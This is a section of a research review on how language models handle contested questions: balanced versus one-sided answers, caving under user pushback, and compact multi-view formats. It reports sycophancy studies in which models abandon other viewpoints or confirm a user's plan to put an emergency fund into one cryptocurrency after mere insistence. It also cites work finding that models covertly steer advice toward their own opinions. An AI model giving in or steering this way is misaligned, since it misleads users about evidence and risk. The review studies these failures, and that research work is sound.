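### What readers wrote about balanced answers

All the answers in PARETO had to fit into about 150 words, so the experiment shows how people react to a balanced answer that is no longer than the alternatives, but not how length affects approval. After rating each answer, participants wrote what they liked or disliked about it. Stray and colleagues used a language model to help list common reasons, then had a model label the comments on answers with very high or very low ratings.

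Participants liked 42% of the balanced answers by this standard, compared with 37% of the models' default answers and 34% of the one-sided ones. They disliked 4% of the balanced answers, 7% of the defaults and 14% of the one-sided ones. The next table gives the share of comments in each group that mentioned a reason.

| Reason | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked: clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
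| Liked: presents both sides evenly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Liked: takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Disliked: unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disliked: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Disliked: doesn't answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Disliked: one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |

Readers complained about clarity at nearly the same rate for balanced and default answers. These complaints came from 20% of the 4% who disliked a balanced answer, or 0.8% of everyone who read one, and from 10% of the 7% who disliked a default answer, or 0.7% of its readers. For both kinds of answer, 0.4% of readers complained about false balance and about 30% praised clarity. The complaint figures for balanced answers are based on few comments, roughly 30 about clarity and 15 about false balance.

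The difference in directness is larger. About 7% of all participants who read a default answer liked it and praised it for taking a reasoned stance, compared with about 4% of those who read a balanced answer. One participant liked a default answer from Grok on gun control because it "immediately stated" its answer.

Some of the criticism would be hard to avoid. A participant who rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin". The participant was objecting to hearing the other side of a dispute about values, so the comment isn't evidence of false balance as defined earlier. Nearly half of those who disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided, although it gave each side a paragraph. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

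Complaints about incoherence may have a simpler cause. The arguments behind the balanced answers were not attributed to anyone, so a reader could see a claim in one paragraph and its denial in the next, with no sign that they came from different groups. Naming the group that holds each view would add only a few words.

### Asking for a straight answer

When told to answer in one word, models mostly leave out other views. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 160 prompts on ten topics. Each prompt stated the user's belief, for example that abortion is totally justified, then asked a question about it and told the model to answer yes or no and briefly explain. The models gave "balanced reasoning" instead of a yes or no in at most 11% of cases for any topic, model or reasoning setting, and usually in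 none. Most of the exceptions were about abortion and LGBT rights. The 11% may overstate how often several views appeared, because the category also includes refusals and hedging.

The answers were direct but not very stable. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons that supported or challenged the user's belief. The yes-or-no answer then followed this instruction 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic (79% on abortion). A rate of 50% would mean the instruction had no effect. On topics of opinion, the explanations tended to pick arguments that fitted the answer and ignore opposing ones. A user who insists on one word therefore gets a clear reply, but different phrasing might have reversed it.

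Models often give an undecided answer when the format allows it, so the low rate of balanced reasoning doesn't mean that they have firm opinions. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their priorities and included "depends" and "equal preference" as options, the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases.

In ordinary conversation, whether an assistant takes a position depends on the product. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. The scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took the user's side whatever the user's politics, while Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude gave strongly conservative users a position 35% of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else. All six assistants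 agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to take sides and declined as a matter of policy.

Timoneda counts an answer without a position as a refusal. This is reasonable for measuring whether users get a position, but it puts a full account of four views in the same category as "I can't discuss this". *Clash of Languages* similarly rates hedging from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to an answer with so many competing perspectives that it becomes non-committal. That makes sense when a user has asked for an argument for one side, but on an open question such a scale could penalise the content that a coverage score rewards.

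An evasive answer tells the reader less than one that presents several perspectives. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes how models replied to opinions from a Reddit forum for unpopular views. When a user complained that political groups were hypocritical and cited hostile comments online, models replied that online discussions can become heated. Other replies called the user's feelings valid. Neither kind of reply takes a side or explains why people disagree.

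Some users want a recommendation, and evidence suggests they don't only want one that matches their own view. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read advice on dilemmas and favoured an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision. The study measured which adviser people chose, so it doesn't show whether they reconsidered. A recommendation may also favour one side without the user noticing, and a list of views reduces that risk. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that the six models it tested covertly steer advice towards their own opinions on questions with no correct answer, such as whether to cancel student debt.

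### When the user pushes back

A model can present several views at first and drop them when the user objects. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that coverage scores miss this because they rate each response separately rather than the conversation as a whole. They wrote 198 two-turn exchanges on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In the first turn, the user asks for guidance and makes a claim that involves values. In the second, the user insists on a stronger version of the claim without new evidence or argument.

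In one example, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns that the money might lose its value just when the user needs it. The user calls the model too cautious and tells it to just confirm the plan, and the model does.

To score such exchanges, the researchers ask three things about the second response. *S* is 1 if the response marks its view as one among others, *G* is 1 if it points out the conflict with other views or with the evidence, and *R* describes how it treats its earlier position. *R* is 1 if the model holds its position with reasons or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if the grounds are mixed and 0 if it simply gives in. Averaged over the set *T* of responses to pressure, the score is

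$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} S_t\, G_t\, R_t.$$

Because the formula multiplies the three values, a response that fails on any of them scores 0. The cryptocurrency exchange fails on all three.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 exchanges) | GPT-4o (100 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Second response moved towards the user | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions with a principled reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
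| Share of revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score (PRS) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude marked its view as partial in 24.7% of first responses and 11.6% of second ones. Most first responses were therefore not very pluralistic, and the pressure made the second ones less so. Scores were lowest on relationships and work, where no fact could show that the user was wrong.

These figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. In a third of the exchanges, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it could be an improvement. Annotators also had to code doubtful revisions as giving in, which probably raises the reported share of giving in, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound. The figures also come from two models that are now old.

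Newer models and longer conversations show a similar pattern. Nogueira and colleagues published a five-turn conversation in which a supporter of decriminalising abortion in Brazil asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its opinion. Its first reply mentioned substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn, it said the evidence favoured decriminalisation from a public health perspective. In a second conversation, the user argued without asking for an opinion, and the model said it would "stop playing devil's advocate". Across the 13 assistants, the user's skill at arguing seemed to matter only when an assistant started with an opinion. Assistants that started out neutral gave way to weak and strong arguers alike. This is a problem for multi-perspective answers, which usually start from a neutral position.

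*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) finds that even-handed answers can shift towards the user's side as early as the first question when that question is polarised, though the model's own leaning on the topic limits the shift.

Current training may do little to stop models from dropping a second viewpoint under pressure. *SPINE* (2026), a test of sustained pressure, notes that safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, but no equivalent goal teaches a model to hold a correct factual claim against a persistent user. Keeping a second viewpoint in the conversation probably gets even less training, since there may be no single claim to defend. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained models to resist pressure and reduced how often they gave in to a follow-up challenge by 0 to 4 percentage points. For Gemma 2, the share of stances on opinion questions that stayed the same under pressure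 rose from 93.7% to 96.1%. This training solves only part of the problem, because a model can hold one opinion steadily and still leave out all the others.

Developers should also distinguish between two kinds of pushback. A user who asks "Which would you choose?" is requesting a different kind of answer, and the model can choose, give its reason and keep a sentence about who would choose differently. If the user says "Admit that I'm right", the model has no new reason to change what it wrote about the other views.

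### Shorter formats

A developer can save words without dropping views by starting with a one-sentence summary and making the rest conditional on what the reader values:

> People disagree about rent control mainly because it protects current tenants but may reduce the supply of rental homes. A limit on rents makes sense if you care most about keeping current tenants in their homes. If you care most about future tenants finding a flat, it makes sense to leave rents alone and make building easier. Limiting yearly increases in older buildings only would give you some of both. If you think taxpayers should bear the cost instead of landlords, the government should help poorer households pay their rent. I can give the full case for any of these.

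This answer covers all four views in 92 words, whereas giving each view 60 words would take 240. A voice assistant could read it aloud in about 37 seconds. None of the studies above tested this format against a longer one, so the evidence for it is indirect.

The opening sentence adds the least length and helps listeners most. It should explain what the disagreement is about, because "this is a complex issue with many perspectives" takes the same space and is uninformative. Many people will read no further, so if the opening sentence mentions only tenants and landlords, they will think the question has two sides.

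The conditional sentences help someone who has to decide, because they give a recommendation for each set of priorities without choosing the priorities. This fits the finding that people welcome advice based on their own values. But each sentence contains a factual claim. "If you care most about future tenants, leave rents alone" assumes that a rent limit would reduce the supply of homes. If economists disagree about the size of that effect, the model should mention the disagreement, or readers will mistake a disputed prediction for a value judgment. The format is less helpful to people who rank several values about equally. A model's leaning can still affect which priorities it lists and which policy it attaches to each.

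A cap on the number of views saves more words but leaves some people out. In the invented country that debated compulsory voting, a cap of three would lose little. On a question with ten evenly supported views, it would leave out 70% of people, so the unweighted coverage score could be no higher than 0.3. If a developer uses a cap, a proportional method should choose which views to include, and the answer should at least mention that other positions exist.

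Giving details only on request lets readers control the length. A council member can ask for the full case for rent subsidies while everyone else stops after 92 words. But people may open only the case they already agree with. Their request may also reveal a belief, and PluralEval found that models then leave out opposing views. An app could guard against this by keeping one-line versions of the other views on the screen while the reader has one view open. A voice assistant could end the longer explanation by naming the alternatives again, which would take about ten seconds.
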